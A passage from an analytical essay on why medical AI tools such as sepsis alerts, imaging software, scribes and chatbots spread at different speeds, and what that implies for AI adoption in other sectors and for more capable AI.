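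| Colonoscopy | Clinic | Clinic pays; patients' gain is uncertain | Authorisation needed | Doctor doing the examination | Marks on the live video |
| Scribes | Usually the hospital | Hospital pays and may bill more; doctors save effort | Usually exempt | Doctor who signs the note | Checking a draft instead of typing |
| Chatbots | Doctor or patient | Often free; the user gains | Often exempt for doctors; less clear for patients | Doctor, if one is involved | None required |

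The second table gives the results.

| Case | Strength of evidence | Speed of uptake | Benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts | Weak when hospitals installed them; better since | Hundreds of hospitals in about three years | Probably fewer deaths with two systems, not shown for Epic's |
| Radiology software | Few randomised trials | Patchy after a decade | Not shown for most products |
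| Mammography | One very large randomised trial | Fast in Copenhagen, slow in most other places | More cancers found; effect on deaths unknown |
| Colonoscopy | Dozens of randomised trials, mostly counting polyps | Uneven | More polyps found; effect on cancer unknown |
| Scribes | Two randomised trials of doctors' time and burnout | Nearly two thirds of Epic hospitals by mid-2025 | Not measured |
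| Chatbots | One large randomised trial in clinics | Doctors using AI for research summaries rose from 6% to 39% in three years | Better notes, but no significant gain in recovery |

### Regulation and evidence

Device rules explain only part of the difference in speed. The three kinds of AI that mostly avoid them spread quickly, and the three that need authorisation did not. But the FDA has authorised more than 1,400 AI devices, and hospitals still make little use of many of them. In Europe, Copenhagen was using Transpara routinely in 2021, yet other countries' screening programmes were still testing or "exploring" AI five years later. Device rules can't explain that wait, because the software was already available. Rules about who must read an image explain more of it, as in Germany, where the guideline requires two radiologists.

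The strength of the evidence explains even less of the difference in speed. Mammography software has stronger trials behind it than AI scribes, but it is not far ahead of them in adoption. Most Epic hospitals bought scribes before the first randomised trial of them came out.

Weak evidence slowed some products, but only where someone could demand better evidence. Insurers declined to pay for imaging software without studies of patient benefit, and guideline panels held back from recommending AI-assisted colonoscopy. Nobody had to approve the evidence for Epic's sepsis model or the chatbots doctors use.

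Hospitals may not be equipped to make that check themselves. More than 90% of health systems have deployed AI from outside companies, but only 44% have a dedicated platform for testing it first, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Most health systems lack dedicated AI testing platforms*. Some systems without a platform may test in other ways. The US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that hospital leaders may not know which tools suit their institution.

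### The Peterson institute's case for payment

The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), the non-profit that examined scribes' effect on billing, thinks payment is perhaps the most important barrier. *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care* (Owens, 2026) describes an October 2026 report in which PHTI argues that AI has spread fastest in uses that fit the American payment system. Most of these uses are administrative, such as billing and claims management.

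American insurers mostly pay separately for each visit or procedure, an arrangement called *fee-for-service*. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) uses high blood pressure to show why this discourages AI that treats patients. Fewer than one in four American adults with the condition have it under control, so better treatment could help many people.

Without AI, a patient brings readings taken at home to an appointment, and the doctor adjusts the dose and bills for the visit. With *assistive* AI, software follows the readings between visits and suggests a new dose. A clinician has to approve it, which takes time they could have spent on a billable appointment. One clinician at a PHTI workshop complained that assistive AI "just ends up dropping more work on clinicians". With *autonomous* AI, the software adjusts the dose itself, so the practice loses visits it used to bill for.

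A billing code for the software would cause the opposite problem. An extra AI consultation costs almost nothing to provide, so a fixed fee for each one would reward providers for selling as many as possible.

Some insurers instead pay a fixed amount per patient, known as *capitation*, or give bonuses for good results. A practice that keeps patients healthy with fewer visits can then come out ahead. PHTI still expects slow adoption under these arrangements, for several reasons:

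- The practice has to retrain staff and decide when the software may act alone, and it pays for this before it sees any savings.
- Most practices have contracts with many insurers, and it is impractical to redesign care for only some of their patients.
- When a patient's health improves, it is hard to tell how much the software contributed, so it is hard to justify buying it.

PHTI supports this with a survey of 276 organisations whose contracts reward them for controlling costs. Only a third had adopted digital technology for what PHTI calls a "high-priority, pervasive chronic condition". But the 2023 study it cites is about digital treatment for opioid addiction, so it is weak evidence about AI. We also can't tell from the one-third figure whether organisations paid by the visit adopted less.

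The payment argument is strongest when comparing scribes with radiology software. A hospital can earn more with a scribe under the existing rules, but it often can't bill for AI that reads a scan. Payments for imaging AI have also been inconsistent. *Why AI is good for our health but may hurt our wallets* (2024) reports that AI analysis of breast ultrasound was paid at a similar rate to an ordinary ultrasound, while payment for an AI-supported heart CT for clogged arteries was two to three times the out-of-pocket cost of the scan. Heart CT software also dominates the insurance claims for AI. This fits PHTI's account, but hospitals have little reason to file claims for services that aren't well paid, so claims data would make any well-paid service look popular.

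Payment explains two of the fast cases less well. Chatbots spread without any insurer paying for them, and hospitals installed sepsis alerts even though they couldn't bill extra for them. England's fund paid for chest-scan software directly, but most of the hospitals were still late. Payment seems to matter most when a product is expensive and the buyer has to earn the money back.

The effects of payment and regulation are also hard to separate. Caroline Pearson, PHTI's director, told Owens that administrative uses of AI "are not regulated, and they can make money". Either reason alone might explain why they spread.

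A new Medicare programme may help settle how much payment affects the uptake of AI. ACCESS, which started in July 2026 and will run for ten years, pays companies to manage chronic conditions. They get half the money in advance and the rest only if patients' results are good enough. The rates are low, so companies have a strong reason to automate. In November the Medicare agency published a plan that includes extending this approach to primary care (Bettelheim, 2026, *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*).

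If AI for blood pressure spreads quickly in ACCESS and slowly elsewhere, PHTI's case will be stronger. But PHTI expects the programme to attract mainly new companies, because participants can't take other Medicare payments for the same patients. New companies have no existing workflows to redesign, so this comparison won't isolate the effect of payment.

### Lawsuits

Liability varies less than anything else in the tables, so it can't explain most of the difference in speed. The doctor usually faces the most legal risk. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in an Alabama wrongful death case about a heart screening tool, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors who use AI as intended. By then, most doctors were already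 using AI despite the risk of a lawsuit.

Liability could still discourage the use of imaging software in particular. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a second case from the simulated-juror experiment that Beger described. When AI had flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. In both this case and the lung cancer one, jurors sided with the patient more often when the AI had flagged the problem than when it had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer jurors ruled against the doctor after learning how often the AI makes mistakes.

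A radiologist who overrules imaging software takes a legal risk, and may order an unnecessary scan to avoid it. The software can also leave a record that it flagged a particular spot on a particular day. A question typed into a chatbot on a doctor's own phone probably never reaches the patient's file, which may be one reason doctors feel freer to ask it.

### What hospital technology chiefs turn down

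Hospitals also don't use AI because they doubt it is good enough or that they need it. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* that in October 2026 technology chiefs at several health systems, including Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts and Reid Health in Indiana, were still refusing to deploy some kinds of AI.

These refusals don't show a general hostility to new technology. Mass General Brigham had built its own remote programme for high blood pressure, in which an algorithm guides treatment and pharmacists oversee staff without a clinical licence who help patients. PHTI reports that the programme showed promise but was hard to expand, partly because it needed investment and had no lasting source of payment.

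Reid Health now starts with a problem it needs to solve and then looks for software. Its technology chief, Muhammad Siddiqui, told Becker's Hospital Review that "a promising tool is not a good enough reason to start" (*AI regrets?*). Other health systems bought too early and later dropped tools that patients ignored or that Epic had made redundant, including a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and AI cameras for falls at Renown (Bruce 2026, *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*). If a hospital expects Epic to add a feature soon, waiting can be sensible.

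Chief Healthcare Executive's *Why many health leaders remain hesitant about AI* reports that many executives are also uneasy about AI's reliability for clinical work, although two thirds of those polled were investing in AI to improve patient care. *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, covers a survey in which 62.5% of health system leaders named misinterpretation of data as the top risk of AI without human oversight. That survey may have had as few as eight respondents, since all the results the article gives (12.5%, 50%, 62.5% and 75%) are multiples of one eighth.

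Radiology has been slow to adopt AI partly because narrow tools can't do most of a radiologist's work. But a tool's capability predicts how much it will help better than it predicts how fast it will spread. Epic's first sepsis model spread quickly despite performing badly, while mammography software performs well and has still spread slowly.

The amount of reorganisation required fits the six cases somewhat better. Doctors can use a scribe or chatbot without anyone else changing how they work, whereas a screening programme that gives up its second reader has to change its rules and staffing. Even so, Copenhagen bought and installed its software in three months. Reorganisation seems to matter more after adoption. In England, for example, faster X-ray reports didn't lead to faster diagnoses.

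### New technology and a new route at the same time

Unlike the slow cases, the fast ones mostly use newer, general models, which individuals can often start using without asking an institution. If chatbots spread faster than radiology software, the reason could be the technology or how it reached doctors. These explanations are hard to separate, which is the main confound in using medicine to predict how fast AI will spread.

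A narrow tool that doctors could adopt on their own would be a useful comparison, but hardly any exist. A radiologist, for example, can't easily run a private fracture detector on the hospital's scans. Some general models, however, have been introduced through institutions, and their record is mixed.

American hospitals took up AI scribes quickly. Beger cites a survey of 43 health systems in which every one reported some adoption activity by late 2024, though that could mean only a small trial. Hospitals have been much slower with agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps on its own. *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI* (McHugh and Higley, 2026) reports that only 3% of health systems have deployed it. Agentic AI is newer than scribes, which may partly explain the low figure. Still, a general model doesn't guarantee fast adoption by hospitals.

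AI scribes allow a rough comparison between adoption by individual doctors and adoption through employers. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Change management* (2026) reports that 28% of Canadian physicians used a scribe by the end of 2025 without hospital-wide installation, helped by public bodies that approved suppliers in advance. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 28% of doctors used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and many of them probably got it through an employer. The questions differ too much for the matching figures to mean much, but they give no sign that scribes spread much faster when doctors adopted them individually.

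The route also depends on what data the software needs. A doctor can ask ChatGPT a general question without involving the hospital, but needs its cooperation to connect ChatGPT to the hospital's files. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio delayed its links to ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot until it had finished security work on those files, its technology chief told Becker's Hospital Review (*The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*). Individual adoption may therefore be fast partly because it leaves out patients' records, even though including them would make the advice more useful.

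OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare can now connect to Epic's record software. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reports technology chiefs' reactions to the connection, all of which included the same condition. How quickly hospitals turn it on will be a better test of their effect on adoption than doctors' use of chatbots on phones, because doctors already use the same kind of model without the hospital's involvement.

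Epic's first sepsis model is the best evidence so far that AI can spread quickly without being a general model. It was a narrow tool, but hospitals took it up quickly because it came with their record software.

### How 80% adoption can produce little benefit

Speed of adoption is only one part of the effect on patients. A simple formula shows the others:

*population benefit = reach × share of encounters × effect per encounter*

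Reach is the share of doctors who use the tool at all. The share of encounters is how often those doctors use it, and the effect is how much it helps when they do. The example below estimates how many treatment failures a chatbot for doctors might prevent.

| Part of the formula | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 80% | Close to the American Medical Association's headline figure of 81% for AI of any kind |
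| Share of encounters | 10% | Beger's 27 million encounters a month among 650,000 OpenEvidence users, assuming 20 patients a day and 21 working days |
| Effect per encounter | 5 fewer failures per 1,000 | Best estimate from the Kenyan trial, assuming it applies to other clinics and tools |

The estimate of reach is generous because the 81% includes doctors who weren't sure. The share of encounters is about 10%: 27 million encounters a month divided among 650,000 doctors is about 42 each, out of an assumed 420. The estimate of the effect is the least certain number because the Kenyan result was not statistically significant.

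Multiplying 0.8 by 0.1 by 5 gives 0.4 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 visits. If treatment would otherwise fail in 20 of every 1,000 visits, roughly the rate in Kenya, it would fail in 19.6. The trial's range of plausible effects is wide, so the change could range from about one fewer failure per 1,000 visits to a very slight increase.

Changing one number at a time shows what limits the benefit.

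| Scenario | Reach | Share of encounters | Fewer failures per 1,000 uses | Fewer failures per 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 5 | 0.4 |
| Every doctor adopts | 100% | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Doctors use it in half of visits | 80% | 50% | 5 | 2.0 |
| The tool prevents every failure | 80% | 10% | 20 | 1.6 |

Getting the last fifth of doctors to adopt the tool would make little difference. Even a perfect tool would prevent fewer than a tenth of failures if doctors consulted it in one visit out of ten. Using the existing tool in half of visits would do more good than perfecting it without increasing its use.

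The example probably understates the benefit in one way, because doctors don't choose at random when to ask for help. If they mostly ask about difficult patients, the effect per use could be several times larger. Small effects can also be worth having when a tool is cheap, since a reduction of 0.4 per 1,000 means 400 fewer failures per million visits.

The formula also shows an advantage of slow institutional adoption. When the Copenhagen region adopted Transpara, the software began reading nearly every mammogram in the programme. AI Consult likewise checks every visit for the clinicians who have it, unlike the button it replaced. Doctors who adopt a tool individually decide whether to use it with each patient. Surveys that count anyone who uses AI therefore overstate the importance of individual adoption.

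### Do the boldest or the most cautious set the pace?

The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace at which AI spreads. In medicine, whether that is true depends on how many people have to agree to adopt it.

A doctor can use a chatbot without anyone's consent, so keen doctors quickly push up the adoption figures. But in England's chest-scan programme, any one of several approvals could delay the start, so the timing often depended on the slowest committee.

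Bold adopters don't necessarily lead others to adopt AI. Most other screening programmes did not follow Copenhagen, perhaps because waiting doesn't lose them patients to a foreign competitor. Bold adopters have more influence in billing, where insurers' cuts put pressure on hospitals without AI to adopt it.

The total benefit to patients depends on both how many doctors use the tool and how often they use it. In the example above, if one doctor in ten used it in every visit and nobody else used it, it would prevent 0.5 failures per 1,000 visits, slightly more than when 80% of doctors use it in a tenth of their visits. A few doctors who always use the tool can therefore do as much good as many who use it occasionally, but 90% of patients would get nothing from it until their own doctors started using it.

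## Whether other sectors share medicine's frictions

Health care was behind other sectors in adopting AI a few years ago, but it is doubtful that it still is. Other sectors share only some of the obstacles it faces. People who use medicine to forecast how AI will spread elsewhere usually assume that health care is behind and that other sectors face the same obstacles.

### Is health care still behind?

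The best-known evidence of a lag comes from job advertisements. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care?*, searched millions of online job postings for those that required AI skills. Fewer than 3% of the hospitals in their data posted even one between 2015 and 2018, and health care was well below most other industries. Larger hospitals and those that paid their doctors a salary were more likely to post such jobs. In a 2022 essay for the Brookings Institution, *Why is AI adoption in health care lagging?*, Goldfarb and Teodoridis attributed the lag to the limits of the algorithms, poor access to data, regulation and misaligned incentives.

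Job advertisements were a reasonable measure of AI adoption when using AI usually meant hiring people to build it. But a hospital that switched on Epic's sepsis model didn't need to advertise for machine learning engineers, and neither does a doctor who uses a chatbot. Lightcast's *Healthcare Is Not Immune to AI Disruptions*, which also looks at demand for AI skills, puts health care behind even construction, but health care is far ahead of construction when the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they *use* AI.

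The Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". About 8.3% of health care businesses reported such use in 2025, compared with 23.2% in information services and 11.6% in finance and insurance, according to TechTarget. The bureau then widened the question to any business function, and health care has since been slightly above the average for all businesses. In the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Part of this improvement may come from office work, which the old question left out.

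The wording has since changed again. An executive order made the Census Bureau start asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" in October (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Health care's lead in the latest survey was only 0.3 percentage points, so it is safest to call the sector average.

The table draws on the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) and Garcia Luna's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026). It also includes a payments-based ranking from the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

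| Sector | Businesses using AI in early 2026 (Census) | Rank by payments to AI companies (Ramp) |
|---|---|---|
| Information, including software and publishing | About 40% | 1 |
| Finance and insurance | About 34% | 2 |
| Health care and social assistance | About 20% | 5 |
| Retail | About 14% | 4 |
| Manufacturing | About 12% | 3 |
| Construction | Under 10% | 6 |
| Hotels and restaurants | Under 10% | 7 |

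Ramp handles companies' spending, and its index counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of businesses used AI in September 2026 by this measure, more than twice the Census rate. Ramp's sample includes only businesses whose payments it can see, and they may be more eager than most to adopt new software. The index also leaves out free tools and AI built into other software. It probably understates health care's use of AI, because doctors get OpenEvidence free and many hospitals will get a scribe as part of Epic's record system.

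Counting businesses gives small firms as much weight as large ones. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. One found that 18% of firms used AI, another that 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and the third that 78% of workers were at firms that used AI. All three can be true because 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with 250 or more make up under 1% of firms and employ 56% of workers. In the Census figures, a hospital with thousands of staff counts as much as a two-person dental practice. The official classification also puts drug companies in manufacturing, not health care.

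Surveys of workers give conflicting results on whether health care lags in AI use. Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists* reports Gallup's finding that 13% of health care workers used AI daily, compared with 12% of the whole workforce. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026) describes a Census household survey from March 2026 in which about a third of health care workers had used AI at work in the past week, compared with 41% of other workers. Adjusting for age, education, income and type of employment widened the gap to 12.2 points. Only about one in ten people responded to the Census survey, so neither result is decisive.

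Health care is therefore somewhere near the middle, well behind software and finance and ahead of building sites and restaurants.

### Where medicine's obstacles exist elsewhere

Roughly a fifth of American workers, including lawyers, electricians and pilots, need a licence for their job. Licensing rules determine who may do the work but seldom restrict which tools they may use. In November 2025, 62% of workers in professional services, which include law and accounting, and 63% in finance used generative AI at work, the highest rates among the large industries that Allen compares. Licensing is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will soon replace lawyers, but it gives little reason to doubt that they will use it.

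Third-party payment is much rarer outside medicine. A retailer that gets its accounts done in half the time keeps the saving, at least until competitors force its prices down. Governments pay for most schooling, though, and a defence contractor whose costs are reimbursed gains little from cutting them. Still, arguments based on medicine's payment rules don't apply to most private businesses.

Businesses in any sector can be sued over AI's mistakes, but the stakes vary enormously. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about 800 Canadian dollars because its chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. A company can absorb many such mistakes while it improves its chatbot, but a hospital can't accept missed heart attacks as part of improving its AI.

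Slow feedback is a separate problem from harmful errors, though they often occur together. The main result of the MASAI trial of mammography software appeared three years after recruitment ended. Schools, courts and child protection services also wait years to learn whether a decision was right. Many of the prediction tools Narayanan and Kapoor counted came from such fields, so their evidence of slow adoption comes disproportionately from fields where feedback is slow.

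Banks, law firms and tax advisers hold data that is about as sensitive as medical records. That sensitivity can delay connecting AI to a firm's files, as it did at some hospitals, but finance is still one of the heaviest users of AI.

Finance is the hardest sector to explain if these obstacles account for the overall pattern. It is heavily regulated, it holds private data and its mistakes are expensive, yet its adoption rate is more than three times that of construction. Garcia Luna suggests that adoption depends on how far a sector has digitised its work and how much data it has, which fits the table better than regulation does. Businesses that don't plan to use AI most often say that it doesn't apply to what they do, and only about 20% mention safety concerns. According to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, the second most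 common reason is not knowing what AI can do. A roofing company, for example, mostly needs AI that can do roofing work, and changing licensing or payment rules would not provide it.

However, these surveys don't show whether firms use AI for their sector's central work. Sales and marketing is the most common use, at 52% of adopting firms, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. A bank counts as an adopter whether it uses AI to write advertisements or to approve loans. Liability and regulation could therefore be holding back the use of AI in loan approval without affecting the adoption rate.

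The next table compares medicine with four kinds of work that differ in how many of its obstacles they share.

| | Medicine | Software | Call centres | Law | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to do the work | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Company often needs a permit |
| Who pays | Often an insurer | The business that saves | The business that saves | Usually the client | The passenger |
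| Who usually answers for errors | Doctor or hospital | Software company, within its contract | The business | Lawyer | Operating company |
| A bad error | Injury or death | Outage or data leak | Wrong refund or lost customer | Lost case or fine | Injury or death |
| Time to find out | Days to years | Minutes for a failed test | Often the same day | Days for a false citation, years for a judgment | Seconds for a crash, years for a reliable death rate |
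| Private data | Patient records | Code and customer data | Customer accounts | Client files | Location and video |

### Software: quick checks and deep use

A programmer can often check an AI system's work by running automated tests. If one fails, the AI can read the error message and try again, many times an hour and without hurting anyone. Once the program is in use, the company can usually undo a bad change. The company also keeps the savings from faster programming and doesn't need anyone's permission to use AI for it.

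AI has improved at programming faster than most forecasters expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. One measure was METR's time horizon, which rates AI by how long the tasks it can complete, mostly in software, take a skilled person. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd also predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 53% a year earlier.

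Adoption is also high among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, where 50% to 60% use AI, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The NC Department of Commerce reports that among information businesses that use generative AI, 34% have employees who use it for coding. That share may be low partly because the information sector includes publishers and broadcasters as well as software companies. Many programmers also work outside the sector, for banks, shops and hospitals, so sector statistics don't clearly show how much AI is used in programming itself, including at the AI companies.

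Software has a validity gap too. Code can pass every test and still be insecure or solve a problem the customer doesn't have, so someone has to spend time reviewing it. The quick feedback loop also disappears when the software controls something dangerous. A company that makes pacemaker software faces much the same testing requirements as other makers of medical devices, however quickly it wrote the code. The amount of friction therefore depends on the task, and the industry is only a rough guide to it.

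### Call centres: few obstacles outside the software

If medicine's obstacles were the main thing slowing AI's spread, call centres should have changed very quickly. The work is mostly text and speech, few agents need a licence, mistakes usually do little harm, and the business that installs a chatbot keeps the savings.

Business surveys show little effect on jobs so far, although they don't single out call centres. According to Garcia Luna, about 96% of American businesses using AI said it hadn't changed how many people they employed over the previous six months. The rest were split evenly between those that had added staff and those that had cut staff. One in ten businesses using AI said it was doing tasks that employees used to do.

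Employment figures can understate the change. Suppose call-centre employment had been growing 3% a year and then fell 5% over three years. It would be about 13% lower than if the growth had continued. Employment figures also don't reflect work that AI has taken over while agents moved to harder calls, just as the number of radiologists didn't reflect the switch from film to digital images.

Even so, call centres suggest that institutions don't cause every delay. Few rules protect these jobs, so employers who could replace most of their agents at a profit would have little reason to wait. Companies that still employ agents probably do so because chatbots can handle only some of the calls, or because it takes time to connect chatbots to the systems that issue refunds and change bookings. Both explanations fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

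### Law: cheaper work and the same bill

Law shares more of medicine's frictions than software does. American states generally let only licensed lawyers give legal advice or represent someone else in court, and the lawyer is responsible for everything in a brief. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The other side noticed because it couldn't find the cases. Lawyers therefore get quick feedback on this kind of error, but it may take years to learn whether an argument was wise.

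Clients usually pay their lawyers themselves, which avoids medicine's third-party payment problem, but hourly billing creates a similar disincentive to save time. A firm that does ten hours of work in five loses half its fee, much as a doctor loses money by making a visit unnecessary. A fixed fee would remove this disincentive, and a company's own legal department doesn't have it.

Lawsuits also have a problem that most medical care doesn't, because each side is trying to outdo the other. Suppose two companies in a dispute each spend $100,000 on research and drafting, and AI halves the cost of every document. If they file the same number of documents as before, each saves $50,000. But each can gain an advantage by filing more. If both file twice as many, each spends $100,000 again, neither has gained on the other, and the judge has twice as much to read.

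Lawyers would then be using AI heavily while their clients paid as much as before. Judges' time would become more of a bottleneck, so cases could take longer. This resembles the contest between hospitals and insurers over AI-written notes more than anything in treatment. The available data can't confirm it because, as Allen points out, they don't separate lawyers from the consultants, engineers and advertising agencies in the same sector. It wouldn't apply to wills, simple contracts and other work without an opponent, where cheaper drafting could lower prices or help people who now go without a lawyer.

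Medicine is therefore a fairly good guide to AI *replacing* lawyers, which would require changes to licensing and liability. It is a worse guide to how much lawyers will use AI or what they will charge.

### Self-driving cars: a slow start before a faster expansion

Waymo's self-driving cars took more than a decade to go from first tests to anything like widespread use. The project began at Google in 2009. It opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area, and the larger expansion to other cities came several years later.

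Testing the safety of self-driving cars takes a long time because fatal crashes are rare. American roads have about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car has a lower death rate than this, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death. A hundred cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take 50 years to cover that distance. Five thousand cars would take one year, but a cautious company won't put 5,000 cars on the road until it has good evidence that they are safe.

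Companies partly get around this by counting injuries and minor crashes, which are far more common than deaths. Medical researchers similarly count interval cancers instead of waiting for deaths from breast cancer. Both substitutes save years but may mislead. For example, a driving system could avoid minor crashes and still be bad at preventing fatal ones.

Self-driving cars resemble medical AI less once they have proved safe. A larger fleet collects evidence faster, which justifies a still larger fleet, and an operator can install the same improved software in all its cars. The operator needs permission and some local testing in each new city, but it doesn't have to persuade thousands of drivers to change how they work. Developers of medical AI usually have to persuade each hospital and then its staff. Driving therefore supports the view that the need to prove safety can delay AI for a decade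 or more, but it gives less support to the view that AI must keep spreading slowly afterwards.

### What AI companies' revenue can measure

Surveys depend on what people count as using AI, so revenue is an attractive alternative measure. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. According to Todd, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion at an annual rate in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

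This is strong evidence against the claim that customers are reluctant to pay for AI. It is more reliable than a survey, where respondents can exaggerate without consequence, because a business that renews a large contract presumably expects to benefit from it.

Revenue is much less informative about how widely AI has spread. Allen notes that a few areas such as software engineering might account for enough use to justify the enormous investment in AI, so total revenue could rise sharply while most sectors changed little. Revenue also leaves out free use, and it falls when prices fall even if people use AI just as much. An "annualised" figure extends the current rate of earning over a full year, so it isn't money the companies have already received. $100 billion is about a third of 1% of annual American output, and some of that revenue comes from customers abroad.

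Revenue also doesn't measure benefit. A hospital's spending on an AI scribe counts the same whether the scribe improves care or only raises bills. Todd finds that AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters expected, but agrees that large effects on GDP and employment haven't appeared. Most businesses that use AI haven't changed their operations to support it, according to the NC Department of Commerce. So the revenue figures are evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor on willingness to buy AI, but don't yet test their claim that reorganising work around it will take decades.

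### Why medicine is a biased test case

Medicine is a good guide to how fast AI will spread in work where a mistake can kill someone, the results take years to appear and the law requires a particular person to take responsibility. Flying passenger planes, running nuclear power stations and deciding whether to take a child into care have most of these features. Medicine is also a reasonable guide to the early years of self-driving cars. It is a poor guide to programming, marketing and routine office work, including in hospitals, where AI scribes spread quickly.

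People chose medicine as an example partly because AI has spread slowly there. Goldfarb and colleagues studied it because low adoption was a puzzle after so much publicity, and Hinton's prediction about radiologists became famous largely because it failed. Anyone who uses a field chosen for its slow uptake to estimate how fast AI spreads in general will underestimate the speed. The AI Futures Project makes the opposite mistake when it generalises from doctors' chatbots, which face unusually few obstacles.

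Medicine also looks worse because randomised trials are routine there and rare in most businesses, so it is one of the few fields where we can see that a popular tool brought little benefit. Other sectors seem to have a gap between use and benefit too. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. These reports are impressions rather than measurements, and they cover years when AI was much weaker. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, which would be noticeable but hardly transformative.

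Using medicine as the example overstates how much licensing and payment rules will slow AI in other sectors, but this does not show that those sectors are benefiting much more from AI. Health care makes up about 18% of the American economy, so a delay there matters even if it is unusual.

A fairer test would choose tasks before anyone knew how fast AI had spread in them. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) comes close because it measures use across occupations and tasks instead of starting with a famous case. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but only 40% of occupations have at least half their workers using it. On that evidence, AI has already reached most kinds of work, and medicine's slowest tools are a poor guide to how quickly people will try it, though they may better indicate how long it takes before most people in a job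 depend on it.

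## What the medical lag implies for much more capable AI

The AI systems that hospitals have been slow to use can't do most of a doctor's job. Forecasters disagree most about what would happen if AI could. Medicine's record might seem to support the following argument:

1. AI has done well on medical tests for years, but patients have gained little.
2. Most of the delay came from obstacles outside the AI.
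3. Those obstacles would take about as long to overcome if AI were much more capable.
4. So even after a takeoff, society would change only over decades.

The record supports the claim about patients fairly well. It less clearly supports the claims that the obstacles lay outside the AI, that they would outlast a takeoff, or that institutions like hospitals have to adopt AI before it changes anything important.

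### Is slow diffusion an excuse for weak AI?

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), calls slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for models that can't yet do the work. Patel argues that companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and a bad choice is costly. An AI that could work like a human employee would be easier to take on, because it could read a firm's files in minutes and learn from its other copies, and a firm that liked one copy could start another. Patel quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants join an economy immediately rather than over decades.

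Patel thinks AI lacks the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said she had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model for that. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has hundreds of such small tasks. Training a model for every one wouldn't be worthwhile, whereas a new employee picks them up while working.

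Radiology fits this account well because its AI tools are narrow. Hospitals would have much more reason to buy a model that could read any scan, write the report and adapt to local equipment in its first week.

The comparison with immigrants works less well for doctors. A doctor who trained abroad generally has to pass American exams and repeat years of hospital training before practising in the United States, however skilled they are. An AI with the same skills would probably face at least as much resistance. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for jobs that a company can give to anyone it likes.

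Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, disagreed with Patel in their February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Large companies adopt it many months later than start-ups do, because their lawyers and security staff have to approve it and managers have to plan how to give it to thousands of developers. Start-ups and large companies buy the same product, so a lack of capability can't explain the delay. But the delay lasts only months, and Amodei expects AI to spread much faster than earlier technologies.

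Medicine's delays have both kinds of cause, and more capable AI would shorten some much more than others.

| Cause of delay | What more capable AI could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging tools that detect one finding | Read the whole scan and draft the report | Checking it on local patients |
| Contracts and paperwork in England | Fill in the forms and connect the software | Committees that rarely meet |
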